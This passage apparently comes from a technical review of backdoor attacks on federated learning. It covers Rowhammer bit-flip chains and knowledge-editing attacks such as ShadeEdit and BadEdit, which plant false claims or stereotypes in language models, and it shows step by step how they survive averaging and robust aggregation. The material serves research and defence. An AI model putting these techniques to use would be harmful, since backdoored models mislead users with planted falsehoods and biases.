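WBP instead alters the list of numbers that a network computes from an image just before the last layer. The attacker chooses a trigger and a set of bits to flip so that this list moves as far as possible from its usual range when the trigger is present and barely changes otherwise. The victim's new last layer learns to classify ordinary lists, so it usually misclassifies the unfamiliar list that a triggered image produces.

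The success rate (ASR) means something different for WBP, because any wrong answer counts. Cai and colleagues exclude images that belong to the class most triggered images end up in, since that answer would be correct for them. WBP had an ASR of 99.6% across six architectures with four datasets each, using about 50 flips on average. Removing the least useful flips reduced the average to 26 and lowered the ASR only to 99.3%. For each pretrained model, the same list of flips worked for every task. Fine-tuning four of the networks for ten times as long lowered their average ASR by only 2.4 points, to 97.5%.

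### The same faults in a federation

In the federated version, the attacker can only flip bits in an honest client's memory, using a program that runs on the client's machine. The client trains on its own data and returns its update without knowing that some of its weights have changed. The attacker doesn't own or control the client and can't poison its data, alter its training or multiply its update.

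Vuillod and colleagues started from WBP because a remote attacker is unlikely to know the federation's task or have any of its data. Ten clients fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18, and the server picked five of them at random for each round. The researchers used WBP's bit flips unchanged on one client. The attack failed because dilution left only a fifth of each change in the global model.

They then multiplied each fault by five, the number of participants. This applies the idea behind model replacement to individual weights, and it restored the backdoor. Heterogeneous data and other clients' training were evidently not the main obstacle.

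An attacker can't do this with Rowhammer, however, because a bit flip doesn't let them choose the new value freely. Suppose they plan to raise a weight from 0.064 to 1.024 by flipping its third-lowest exponent bit. To get the global weight to 1.024 in one round, the client would have to submit 4.864, which no single flip can produce. Apart from 1.024, the only much larger value a single flip can produce comes from flipping the top exponent bit, and it is astronomically large.

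### Reaching the target in steps

Vuillod and colleagues' solution, Chain of Bit-Flips, replaces each planned flip with a series of smaller steps over several rounds. To plan them, the attacker has to predict what averaging will do to the altered weight. They assume that the other participants return the weight almost unchanged, which gives:

w(next) = ((P − 1)w + w*) / P

P is the number of participants in the round, w is the weight in the global model before the fault, and w* is its value after the fault. The attacker uses this predicted average to work out which bit to flip the next time the server picks the client. The attacker stops flipping bits when the weight is within a chosen margin of its target.

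With P = 5 and a margin of 0.1, the weight of 0.064 goes through these steps:

| Participation | Weight received | Effect of the flip | Weight submitted | New global average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | × 16 | 1.024 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.256 | × 4 | 1.024 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0.410 | × 4 | 1.638 | 0.655 |
| 4 | 0.655 | × 2 | 1.311 | 0.786 |
| 5 | 0.786 | × 2 | 1.573 | 0.944 |

The last average is 0.08 below the target, so the chain stops there. Five faults have replaced one.

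From the third step onwards, the submitted weight is above the target, which speeds up the attack. A client that submitted 1.024 every time would need 11 participations to come equally close, because each one would close only a fifth of the remaining gap. The overshoot works like a mild form of model replacement, but the bits limit which scaling factor the attacker can use.

The chain grows quickly with the number of participants per round. By the same arithmetic, this weight would need 11 faults with ten participants and 113 with 100. The attacker flips at most one bit per weight per round, so the client must take part in a separate round for each fault. The attack therefore suits a small group of organisations that train together regularly, rather than a federation of millions of phones.

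### How many faults it took

The main experiments used the image classifiers ResNet-18, VGG-16 and ViT, which has the same transformer design as language models. All three started from public weights pretrained on ImageNet. The clients fine-tuned ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on EuroSat (satellite images), GTSRB (traffic signs) or CIFAR-10, and ViT on CIFAR-100, Pets-37 (cat and dog breeds) or Flowers-102. The clients' data were mildly non-IID, and each result is an average over five runs.

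Vuillod and colleagues also imposed limits to keep the attack feasible with Rowhammer. The attacker could flip only one bit per weight in a round and target only one weight in any memory page, which holds 1,024 weights. They allowed at most ten faults per participation.

| Model and federation | Flips in the original plan | Faults after chaining | Participations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 clients, 5 per round | 36 | 165 | 19 |
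| VGG-16, 10 clients, 5 per round | 39 | 186 | 21 |
| ViT, 10 clients, 5 per round | 42 | 202 | 24 |
| ResNet-18, 100 clients, 10 per round | 36 | 347 | 44 |

With ten clients, the chains averaged between four and five faults each, and the attacker finished between rounds 54 and 64 on average. By round 100, the attack success rate was above 80% for every model and task. Vuillod and colleagues saw no loss of clean accuracy.

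The run with 100 clients eventually reached a similar ASR, with about ten faults per chain. The server would pick a given client about once every ten rounds, so 44 participations would take roughly 440 rounds. One compromised machine out of 100 can therefore be enough if the same clients stay in the federation that long.

As with WBP, ASR in these tests counted any wrong answer to a triggered image, which is a much easier goal than those in earlier sections. A trigger that made a ten-class model guess at random would score about 90%. Ordinary mistakes also count as successes. In the 100-client run, ASR was 80% near the start because the model was still poorly trained, with an accuracy of only about 30%.

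Ordinary mistakes matter less once a model is well trained. ResNet-18 reached 92.9% clean accuracy on traffic signs, so mistakes alone would give an ASR of about 7%. The failed transfer of WBP's flips also shows that a trigger with diluted faults was not enough. But the DeepVenom tests included a trigger with no faults, and Vuillod and colleagues don't report that measurement, so some of the success could come from the trigger itself.

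An attacker who can't control which wrong class a model outputs can make a traffic-sign reader fail when a sign carries a certain sticker, but can't specifically make it read "stop" as "80 km/h". DeepVenom lets the attacker choose the class, but no one seems to have adapted it to federated learning.

### How long the backdoor lasted

After the last fault, the client went back to training honestly. In ResNet-18, the backdoor was still highly effective more than 1,000 rounds later. In VGG-16, the attack success rate was still above 60% at round 1,000, far higher than ordinary misclassification would produce.

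One likely reason is that WBP chooses flips that barely affect clean images, so honest training does little to reverse them, much as with the guard bias in handcrafted backdoors. The learning rate of 0.001 also helps, because fine-tuning makes only tiny changes compared with a flip that moves a weight from 0.064 to 0.944.

In ViT, how long the backdoor lasted depended on the dataset. It was almost undiminished after 500 rounds on Pets-37, but began to fade after about 300 rounds on Flowers-102 and CIFAR-100, and faded faster on CIFAR-100. Vuillod and colleagues point out that the datasets differ in size, so clients did different amounts of training. In each round, a client took 23 training steps on Pets-37, 38 on Flowers-102 and 78 on CIFAR-100.

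The backdoor's durability differs less between the two datasets when training is counted in steps instead of rounds. A client that took part in all 500 rounds of Pets-37 would have trained for 11,500 steps. On Flowers-102, it would have reached that number by round 300, when the backdoor was only starting to fade. The Pets-37 backdoor may therefore have looked more durable because the run ended too soon, which a longer run could test.

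Dataset size can't explain the gap between ResNet-18 and VGG-16, because both were trained on the same data. Vuillod and colleagues suspect that architectural features matter, such as the layers that rescale signals or the connections that skip over layers, but they leave this for later work. They consider the results remarkable compared with backdoors from poisoned data, which usually need extra optimisation to last, but the comparison is loose because they did not run a poisoning attack in the same federation.

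### Higher learning rates

The attack relies on weights staying close to their pretrained values, so faster training should disrupt it. Vuillod and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on traffic signs. They measured how many of the planned faults the attacker could apply. A fault counted only if its bit still had the expected value when the attacker tried to flip it.

| Learning rate | Faults applied, 1 per participation | Faults applied, 10 per participation |
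|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| 0.001 | 84.3% | 97.6% |
| 0.005 | 62.6% | 87.9% |
| 0.01 | Attack unstable or failed | Attack unstable or failed |

An attacker limited to one fault per participation does worse because the attack takes longer and the weights drift further in the meantime. At the two lowest rates, the backdoor still had an ASR of about 94% after 500 rounds. At higher rates, results varied widely between runs and honest training erased the backdoor much sooner.

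Raising the learning rate to defend against the attack can also harm training. At 0.007 and above, the main task became unstable too, and at 0.01 the faults themselves disrupted training. An operator would notice that something was wrong, but would still have a damaged model. Vuillod and colleagues recommend choosing the highest learning rate that already suits the task. Following this advice would not harm a federation that trains well at 0.005, but it would only weaken the attack.

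When one party trains alone, the effect of the learning rate varies considerably between attacks. WBP had an ASR above 98% on all four networks tested when the victim used the same type of optimiser with a learning rate of 0.005. DeepVenom was more fragile in some tests. On ResNet-18 with house numbers, its ASR fell from 95.8% to 58.0% when the victim's optimiser and learning rate differed from those in the attacker's rehearsal.

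### Tight norm clipping

Norm clipping, which scales down any update above a size limit, worked better. A limit of 1 let the backdoor through in part, and lower limits stopped it. Larger limits, which are common in tests of other backdoor attacks, did not. (The paper's formula limits the norm of the client's weights, not of its update. A ResNet-18's weights have a norm far above 1, so the experiments presumably clipped the update, as is usual.)

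In the worked example, the first fault raises a weight from 0.064 to 1.024, a change of 0.96. Ten faults of that size have a combined norm of 0.96 × √10, or about 3, even without the client's ordinary training. If the server limited the norm to 0.25, it would shrink each change to about 0.08, and averaging over five participants would leave 0.016. The global weight would then be 0.080 instead of the planned 0.256. The second step of the chain needs to flip a bit that is 0 in 0.256 but already 1 in 0.080, so that flip would fail and the later steps would no longer match the weight's value.

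Bit flips are harder to keep under a clipping limit than an edited embedding row, because flipping a single exponent bit changes the weight by at least a factor of two. But a tight limit also shrinks honest clients' updates, and Vuillod and colleagues don't say how much their lowest limits slowed training on the main task.

They also designed a version of the attack that accounts for clipping. It restored the backdoor under most clipping limits, but under the strictest, 0.25, it took longer and levelled off at an ASR of about 80%. It also needed around four times as many faults on average and broke the hardware constraints they had set. They conclude that it works as an algorithm but is unrealistic with Rowhammer.

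They tested only these two defences. The coordinate-wise median may well do better, for the same reason it should block a lone client's edited embedding row.

### Protecting the weights themselves

In the DeepVenom tests on single-party training, Cai and colleagues also tried a defence that kept every weight within the range its layer had in the pretrained model. This cut the attack success rate to 18% for VGG-16 and 62% for ResNet-18. An attacker who knew about the limit got the rate back above 91% for both, but needed 52 flips instead of 19 for VGG-16 and 46 instead of 15 for ResNet-18.

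Chained faults also tend to push weights outside their layer's normal range, so the same check could help in a federation. The server could apply it to the global model alone, which would work under secure aggregation. An attacker who adapted to the check would again need more flips, and each flip would become its own chain of faults.

The other defence protects the weights that matter most, for example with error-correcting codes or in a part of the processor that other programs can't tamper with. When Cai and colleagues assumed that the 1,000 most critical weights were locked, WBP's ASR fell below 4% on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, but on VGG-16 and EfficientNet it fell by only about 30%. In federated learning, every client would have to protect its own memory, and the server has no obvious way to check that they do.

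### Simulated faults and real machines

Every federated result here comes from a simulation, and no one has yet physically flipped a bit in a federated client's memory as part of such an attack. The simulations flip any bit the attack plan selects, as long as it has the right value. In real memory, only some cells are vulnerable, and the attacker has to get the right weight into one of them.

The DeepVenom experiments make this plausible on one machine, where the attacker arranged the victim's weights in memory once and then flipped bits at intervals. But a federated client receives a new global model each time the server picks it, and may load it into a different part of memory. The attacker might have to repeat the arrangement for all 19 participations, or 44 in the larger federation. Vuillod and colleagues argue that the gaps between participations help the attacker by giving time to prepare,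 but they accept that a real attack would be complex and leave it to future work.

The simulations also assume that clients train and return all of a model's weights. If clients trained LoRA adapters instead, a flip in the frozen model would stay on the client's machine and disappear when the client next loaded a fresh copy. Clients do send the adapter to the server, but it normally starts from random numbers and zeros, so an attacker would have no published pretrained values to use in planning the flips.

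## Knowledge editing in federated instruction tuning

A client that trains only a LoRA adapter can't send the server an edited embedding row or a flipped bit from the frozen model, but it can still edit the adapter. One obvious method is knowledge editing, which researchers developed to correct single facts in finished language models. *ShadeEdit* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which clients submitted such edits, and their success rate ranged from zero to 100% depending on the editing method, the model and how the server combined updates. The paper's own attack almost always worked, but it relies more on training than on editing.

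### Facts as keys and values

Language models process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. The feed-forward step uses two matrices. The first turns the token's current representation into a longer list of numbers, and the second turns that list into an output, which the model adds to the representation.

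Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the second matrix as a memory. Its input list is a key that identifies a subject, and its output is a value that carries what the model has learned about that subject. They looked for these memories in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They recorded the model's activations, then ran the prompt again with noise added to the subject's embedding so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored one activation at a time to see which ones brought back "Seattle". Restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect, mostly through the feed-forward step.

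Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one association in one of these matrices:

W' = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

W is the original matrix and W' the edited one. The key k represents the subject, and Meng and colleagues average it over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. The new value v*, found by gradient descent, makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris", without otherwise changing how it describes the subject. Wk is the original matrix's output for k, so v* − Wk is the required correction.

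The columns of K are keys collected from Wikipedia, and C = KKᵀ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The top of the fraction is a column times a row, which gives a matrix of the same shape as W. The bottom is a number that scales the change so that W'k equals v* exactly. Of all the matrices that return v* for this key, W' changes the values of ordinary keys the least, measured by squared error.

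Here is an example with two dimensions. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let k = (1, 1) and v* = (1, 3). The correction is (0, 2). Suppose ordinary text uses the first dimension more, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), the denominator is 1.25, and the edited matrix is:

W' = [1, 0; 0.4, 2.6]

The semicolon separates the rows. This matrix returns (1, 3) for the key (1, 1), as intended. For the common key (1, 0), it returns (1, 0.4) instead of (1, 0). Without C in the formula, it would have returned (1, 1) for that key, so including C reduced the error from 1 to 0.4.

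Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements to which the model assigned a low probability. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable in 75% of cases, down from 78% before the edit.

Two later versions of ROME matter for the federated tests. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that the original code used the averaged key in some places and the key of the bare prompt in others. For some facts, this mismatch changed the matrix enormously, and a single edit could leave the model repeating one word. The corrected version, R-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the new answer was more probable than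 the old one in 98% of cases with R-ROME and 62% with the original code.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) introduced EMMET, which can insert up to 10,000 facts at once. For a single fact, its formula reduces to ROME's. An editor can also spread an EMMET edit over several layers, each supplying part of the correction.

### BadEdit: a trigger as the key

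A trigger can serve as a key, just as a subject can. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used this in *BadEdit* to show how a supplier could plant backdoors in finished language models.

A trigger such as "tq" has a different internal representation in every sentence, so one key isn't enough. Li and colleagues take 15 examples of the target task, insert the trigger at a random place in each, and calculate a separate key and value for every one. They also calculate keys and values for the 15 clean originals with their correct answers, so that the edited model still performs the task normally on clean inputs. They apply the edits in several small batches because applying them all at once gave weaker backdoors. Editing GPT-2 XL took two minutes.

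Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gave the attacker's intended output. The table gives ASR before and after the victim trained the edited model on clean data. The clean data was the task's full training set for the first two tasks and a general set of instructions and answers for the other two.

| Task and intended output | GPT-2 XL, before / after | GPT-J, before / after |
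|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: "negative" | 100% / 100% | 100% / 89.3% |
| News topics: "sports" | 99.95% / 99.9% | 100% / 85.1% |
| A person's mother tongue: "Hungarian" | 99.8% / 99.9% | 99.97% / 99.85% |
| Opinions on a topic: a negative one | 96.4% / 82.5% | 96.9% / 84.4% |

Ordinary data poisoning of GPT-2 XL with the same 15 film reviews had an attack success rate of 74%, which fell to 22% after clean training. That comparison favours editing, because 15 examples are far too few for poisoning. Poisoning with all 67,349 training examples reached 99%, but Li and colleagues don't report how well that backdoor survived clean training. Poisoning with the full dataset also reduced exact answers on an unrelated question-answering test from 44.5% to 31.6%, while the edited model scored 44.3%.

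Both models are old, and newer ones may be harder to edit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments for their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, and found that weight-editing attacks that work on earlier models are less effective on modern open ones.

### Writing an edit into an adapter

Instruction tuning trains a language model on instructions paired with good answers. Federated instruction tuning goes back at least to *Towards Building the Federated GPT* (2023). *AFLoRA* (2025) describes the standard method as FedAvg applied to LoRA adapters.

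Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning*, write the adapted weight matrix as:

W' = W₀ + BA

W₀ is frozen. B is tall and narrow, while A is short and wide. A starts with random numbers and B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. If W₀ is 2,048 × 2,048 and the adapter has rank 32, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 4.2 million in W₀.

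ROME calculates a change to a whole matrix, but a client in this setting can change only B and A. Zhang and colleagues adapted R-ROME and EMMET to edit either B alone or the whole adapter. The input passes through A before it reaches B, and A compresses the key k to 32 numbers, Ak. When only B changes, the formula should therefore work with Ak in place of k.

The compression probably makes the edit less precise. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1% in 10,000 dimensions, but by about 18% (1/√32) in 32 dimensions. Real keys aren't random, so these figures are only a rough guide, but with fewer dimensions an edit for one subject is more likely to affect others.

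Averaging is also more complicated than for an ordinary matrix. The server should average the clients' products BA, since the product is what changes the model. The standard method instead averages all the B matrices, averages all the A matrices, and multiplies the two results. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) writes out what this gives:

(Σ p_i B_i)(Σ p_j A_j) = Σ p_i² B_iA_i + Σ p_i p_j B_iA_j (for i ≠ j)

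Here p_i is client i's share. With five equal clients, the product of each client's own B and A has weight 1/25 instead of 1/5, and the remaining weight falls on products of one client's B and another client's A.

The mixed products often compensate for the 1/25 dilution, which would otherwise be severe. All clients start the round with the same A, and Guo and colleagues found that clients' A matrices remain fairly similar after training. An edited B therefore works almost as well with an honest client's A as with the attacker's.

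In a simplified example, B and A are single numbers that equal 1 at each of four honest clients, and a fifth client, the attacker, wants their product to be 9. If the attacker submits B = 9 and A = 1, the averages are 2.6 and 1, so the product rises from 1 to 2.6. That is 20% of the way to 9, the same dilution as when an ordinary matrix is averaged. If the attacker submits B = 3 and A = 3, both averages are 1.4 and the product is 1.96, only 12% of the way. An edit confined to one matrix survives averaging better, but it needs a larger change to that matrix and may be easier to spot.

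The mismatch also harms honest training, so researchers have proposed several alternatives. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error builds up from round to round. A server that averaged the products exactly would remove this error, but would also give an attacker who edits both matrices the full 20%. Freezing A and sharing only B also makes the average exact. In Guo and colleagues' method, clients share A and keep B to themselves, so an edit to B would never leave the attacker's machine.

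### The ShadeEdit tests

Zhang and colleagues simulated ten clients, two of them malicious, and had the server pick five at random in each of 20 rounds. With this sampling, at least one attacker takes part in about 78% of rounds, and attackers make up a fifth of participants on average. The clients trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-3B or Llama3.2-3B, open models with about three billion parameters. The main tests used Qwen and non-IID financial data.

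The attackers tried to plant either the false claim that apple seeds cure cancer or a stereotype linking a racial group with crime. The topic itself acts as the trigger, rather than a rare word, so any user who asks about it should get the planted answer. ASR was the share of 50 rephrasings of the question that produced this answer, so each rephrasing counts for two percentage points.

The table shows the results for the false claim. In FT-Pure, a method from earlier work, the client fine-tunes part of the adapter on the question preceded by random text. The two poisoning columns give the share of doctored examples in the malicious clients' training data. The RFLBAT rule excludes updates that look different from the others, and the SparseFed rule applies only part of the combined update.

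| Server's rule | R-ROME, B only | R-ROME, B and A | EMMET, B only | FT-Pure | 5% poisoning | 20% poisoning | ShadeEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 94% | 98% | 0% | 46% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 100% | 96% |
| Trimmed mean | 60% | 42% | 0% | 26% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0% | 54% | 0% | 8% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| CRFL | 8% | 94% | 2% | 44% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
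| RFLBAT | 62% | 100% | 2% | 58% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| SparseFed | 48% | 94% | 0% | 50% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 0% | 78% | 0% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

### How the direct edits fared

Zhang and colleagues write that existing editing methods fail when applied directly in federated training, but their table supports a narrower conclusion. With R-ROME under plain averaging, the global model gave the false claim in 94% or 98% of answers, so a direct edit can survive dilution when the server runs no defence.

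This is probably because R-ROME edits only one layer. In the two-dimensional example, a fifth of the edit moves the output for the key from (1, 1) to (1, 1.4), a fifth of the way to (1, 3), and repeated edits close the rest of the gap. In the DABS experiments, by contrast, the signal in the client's subnet had to pass through 16 partly edited layers, and the losses multiplied.

This success didn't carry over to every model, however. Under plain averaging, the four versions of the direct edit had the following success rates with the false claim:

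| Edit | Qwen, financial data | Qwen, medical data | Llama, financial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-ROME, B only | 94% | 86% | 0% |
| R-ROME, B and A | 98% | 98% | 58% |
| EMMET, B only | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| EMMET, B and A | 0% | 0% | 92% |

EMMET's failure is puzzling because it uses the same formula as R-ROME when editing a single fact. The difference may be that EMMET spreads the edit over several layers. If the client calculates the changes to later layers with the earlier changes fully in place, averaging breaks that assumption, because the global model contains only part of each change. But EMMET reached 92% on Llama when it edited both matrices, so this can't be the whole explanation.

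Zhang and colleagues also don't report whether the R-ROME and EMMET edits worked in the malicious client's own copy before averaging. Without that result, we can't tell whether averaging diluted the edits or they never worked inside an adapter. In at least two cases, the edit may have broken the model. The paper's accuracy chart shows a score of zero for what appears to be EMMET with both matrices, under both plain averaging and the trimmed mean.

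Robust aggregation weakened the attack more than dilution did. The median reduced the false claim's ASR to zero for all four versions in all three settings. This is expected when at most two of five participants are malicious, because the median of each weight then lies within the range of the honest participants' values. With the stereotype, only R-ROME with both matrices got past the median, with an ASR of 28%, compared with 6% with no attack.

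Multi-Krum and FLAME also blocked R-ROME's false claim completely when R-ROME edited only B. When it edited both matrices, the attack succeeded 54% of the time against Multi-Krum and 78% against FLAME. Splitting the edit makes the change to each matrix smaller, which may have made it harder to detect, even though averaging the matrices separately dilutes the edit more.

The individual figures call for some caution because each task consists of a single statement and the paper gives one number per setting, with no spread between runs. By chance, the final round has no attacker 22% of the time, which could matter for an edit that fades quickly. R-ROME with B alone scored 0% under FLAME with the false claim and 70% with the stereotype, so a different statement can reverse the result.

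### ShadeEdit against ordinary poisoning

ShadeEdit's attack success rate (ASR) under the eight rules was 96–100% for the false claim and 98–100% for the stereotype. Ordinary poisoning at a rate of 20% reached 100% in all the same tests. The poisoning attack comes from *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), where malicious clients trained on harmful answers to weaken the model's safety behaviour. Zhang and colleagues used it to teach the model a planted answer.

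ShadeEdit's advantage in the main tests therefore has to come from accuracy. The paper measures this as the final model's average score on three financial benchmarks and shows it in a bar chart. If the printed values follow the order of the chart's legend, the comparison looks like this:

| Server's rule | 20% poisoning | ShadeEdit | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 79% | 83% | 4 |
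| Median | 82% | 85% | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 81% | 84% | 3 |
| Multi-Krum | 82% | 85% | 3 |
| CRFL | 79% | 86% | 7 |
| RFLBAT | 80% | 85% | 5 |
| SparseFed | 69% | 84% | 15 |
| FLAME | 81% | 86% | 5 |

ShadeEdit does better under every rule, but the gap is large only under SparseFed. Zhang and colleagues argue that clients would probably reject the poisoned model because of its lower accuracy. That might happen at 69%, but at 79% or 82% a client would need to know what score to expect, and in a real federation no one has an attack-free run to compare with.

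At a 5% poisoning rate, accuracy was at most five points below ShadeEdit's and often within two, but the attack success rate for the false claim was mostly between 46% and 76%. A 10% rate might have combined high attack success with a small loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested only two rates, which isn't enough to support their claim that poisoning always has to trade one for the other.

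ShadeEdit compares somewhat better with poisoning outside the main setting. On medical data, 20% poisoning planted the false claim in 86–92% of answers under the four rules tested, while ShadeEdit planted it in 96–100%. On Llama, poisoning matched ShadeEdit except under Multi-Krum, where poisoning reached 92% and ShadeEdit reached 100%.

### Choosing the paraphrases

ROME makes its key more general by putting random text in front of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't capture the ways people rephrase a question, so ShadeEdit uses paraphrases instead.

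Before the attack, the malicious client writes 100 paraphrases of the question, each with the planted answer, and draws several sets of 20 from them. It fine-tunes part of its adapter on each set and records how many steps the training takes. It then tests each result on all 100 paraphrases and rejects any set that doesn't lead the model to give the planted answer to the other 80. Of the remaining sets, it keeps the one that needed the fewest steps. Fewer steps mean a smaller change to the adapter and less risk that the model merely memorises 20 sentences.

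When Zhang and colleagues replaced the paraphrases with the same number of randomly prefixed questions, the edit worked less reliably even in the client's own copy. With the stereotype, it was weaker in the first round and varied more from round to round. The global model's ASR fell as a result. This supports the idea that part of the difficulty is making a good edit at all, before any averaging.

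The paper doesn't make clear whether the 50 test questions were separate from the pool of 100. If they overlapped, the reported ASR would partly measure how well the model answers questions the attacker had used to choose its training set.

ShadeEdit's other component is an adaptive limit on how far the edited parameters may move from the values that honest training gave them, to keep the malicious update from standing out to the server. The adaptive limit helped most clearly under the median, where the false claim did not enter the global model with a fixed limit but reached 96% with the adaptive one.

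### Is ShadeEdit still an edit?

In each round, a ShadeEdit client first trains normally on its own data. It then fine-tunes the adapter in one layer on the 20 chosen paraphrases and submits the result. The planted answer enters through gradient descent on doctored examples, as in data poisoning. The client doesn't use ROME's formula or calculate a key or value.

Like model editing, ShadeEdit changes only a few chosen weights and is meant to change one answer while leaving the rest of the model alone. Yoo and Kwak's embedding attack is similar. ShadeEdit is a borderline case if editing means any direct change to chosen weights, and it isn't editing if the definition requires the attacker to work out the new values without training.

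Meng and colleagues had already compared ROME with a rival editing method, fine-tuning a single layer, both with and without a limit on how far each weight could move. On GPT-2 XL, when they fine-tuned without a limit, the new answer carried over to 88% of paraphrases, but the model kept the right answer for only 40% of similar subjects. With a limit, it kept the right answer for 70% of similar subjects, but the new answer carried over to only 49% of paraphrases. ROME did better on both measures.

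ShadeEdit addresses the paraphrase problem by training on paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues don't test for the other weakness, that a planted answer can spill over to related questions. Their accuracy figures come from general financial and medical benchmarks, which wouldn't show whether the model now gives the same false answer about pear seeds or cherry stones. An attacker might not care about spillover, but it would make the planted answer easier for users to notice.

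FT-Pure is the closest comparison to ShadeEdit in the federated tests because it also fine-tunes part of the adapter. It reached 46% under plain averaging and 0% under the median, compared with 100% and 96% for ShadeEdit. The improvement shows that localised training can be made to work in a federation. It is much weaker evidence about ROME's formula, because ShadeEdit doesn't use it.

### How long the planted answers last

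All the success rates so far were measured at the end of a run in which the attackers were active throughout. To measure durability, Zhang and colleagues removed the attackers after round 20 and let honest clients train for another 40 rounds. The false claim's ASR fell by more than 80%, but the stereotype largely persisted.

The decline is striking because BadEdit's backdoors mostly survived clean training. The honest clients trained on financial data, which presumably had nothing to do with apple seeds, just as BadEdit's victims trained on text without "tq". One difference is that the honest clients train only the small adapter matrices, including those that hold the planted answer, so even unrelated training can disturb it. ShadeEdit also deliberately keeps its edit close to honest values, which may make the edit easier to undo.

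For the stereotype, Zhang and colleagues point to other research suggesting that biased associations resist removal because they fit a model's existing representations better. Their own baseline is consistent with this, since the model without any attack gave the stereotyped answer to between 2% and 6% of the questions but never gave the false health claim. An attacker who strengthens something the model already tends to produce has less to change, and honest training on unrelated data provides no signal to reverse the change.

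The test used only one false fact and one stereotype, so we can't be sure the difference holds for false facts and stereotypes in general. The two questions also differ in wording and in how specific the answer is, which could explain the result. Testing dozens of statements of each kind would show whether the difference is general.

### Similar clients and several claims

The false claim was also harder to plant when clients had similar data. The table gives its ASR for four values of α, where a higher α means that clients have more similar data.

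| α | FedAvg | Median | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.5 (main tests) | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 72% | 0% | 100% |

At α = 5, Multi-Krum stopped the attack completely, presumably because honest updates varied too little to hide a malicious one. Zhang and colleagues consider such uniform data uncommon in practice. That may be true of phones, but data from a few banks or hospitals that collect the same kind of records could come closer to being uniform. The stereotype reached at least 98% at every value of α, which again suggests that it needed a smaller change.

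The number of attackers mattered less. A single malicious client among ten could still plant either statement under plain averaging. In a federation this small, the server would pick that client in about ten of the 20 rounds.

In one test, the malicious client also planted five false facts by inserting them one after another into the same update. The later insertions slightly weakened the first fact, which ended with an ASR above 85%, while the other four came close to 100% within a few rounds. Five is far fewer than the thousands of facts that EMMET can insert into a finished model, and there must be a limit to how many a rank-32 adapter in one layer can hold.

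Zhang and colleagues also mention experiments with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, but the published paper contains no results for them. The evidence therefore comes from two models with 3 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards.

### Related attacks

There seems to be no independent replication of ShadeEdit, and no other attack in which a federated client submits a knowledge edit. The other 2026 papers on malicious clients in federated language models use different techniques. In *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026), the attacker observes the adapter updates of some honest clients and generates malicious ones with similar statistics, but aims to make the whole model worse. *FedLNS* (2026) deals with clients that train a model to predict wrong words in particular contexts. Their goal is closer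 to ShadeEdit's, but they again use training.

A harmless use of knowledge editing may offer attackers a more direct route. In *FLEKE* (2025), each client edits facts in its own model with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that handles many facts at once, and uploads the vectors that describe those edits. Other clients then edit their own models with the vectors relevant to them.

The server never averages these edits, so the dilution that weakened R-ROME wouldn't occur. A malicious client could upload vectors for a false fact, and any client that selected them would apply the edit at full strength. The attacker would first have to get other clients to select its vectors, and no one appears to have tested this attack.

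## Defences against edited weights and the realism of the tests

A federated server can look for an edit in each client's update before averaging, or in the global model afterwards. The edit is at full strength in the update, but some systems hide individual updates from the server. The server can always inspect the global model, but there the edit is mixed with all the other changes from training.

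### Why clipping and the median treat the same edit differently

Suppose a model has a million weights, and one round of honest training moves each of them by about 0.001. The update then has a norm of 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. A malicious client trains in the same way but also raises 25 weights by 0.1 each. The edit alone has a norm of 0.1 × √25 = 0.5, and the whole update has a norm of about √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12.

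A server that clips updates to a norm of 1 divides the attacker's update by 1.12, so each edited weight still moves by about 0.09. Averaging with nine honest updates reduces this to roughly 0.009, which is still nine times the change honest training makes to a weight, and the attacker can repeat the edit in the next round. To shrink the edit to the size of an honest change, the server would have to clip updates to a norm of about 0.011, which would cut honest updates to a hundredth of their size and almost stop training.

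The coordinate-wise median treats each weight separately. For an edited weight, nine clients propose changes of about 0.001 and one proposes 0.1, so the median is an ordinary value and the edit disappears.

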